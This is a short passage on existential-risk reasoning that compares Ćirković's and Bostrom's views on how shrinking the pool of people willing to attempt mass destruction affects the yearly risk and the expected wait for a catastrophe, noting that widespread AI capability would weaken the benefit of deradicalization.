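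Ćirković argues that shrinking the residual, the group of people willing to attempt mass destruction, would delay a catastrophe even if the group never disappeared. Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent applies to a weapon that almost anyone could use, when there might be thousands of willing attackers. If attempts are rare, halving the residual roughly halves the yearly risk and, by Sotos's formula, doubles the median wait for a catastrophe. Deradicalization therefore helps most while few people have the ability to cause mass destruction, and much less if AI gives that ability to nearly everyone.
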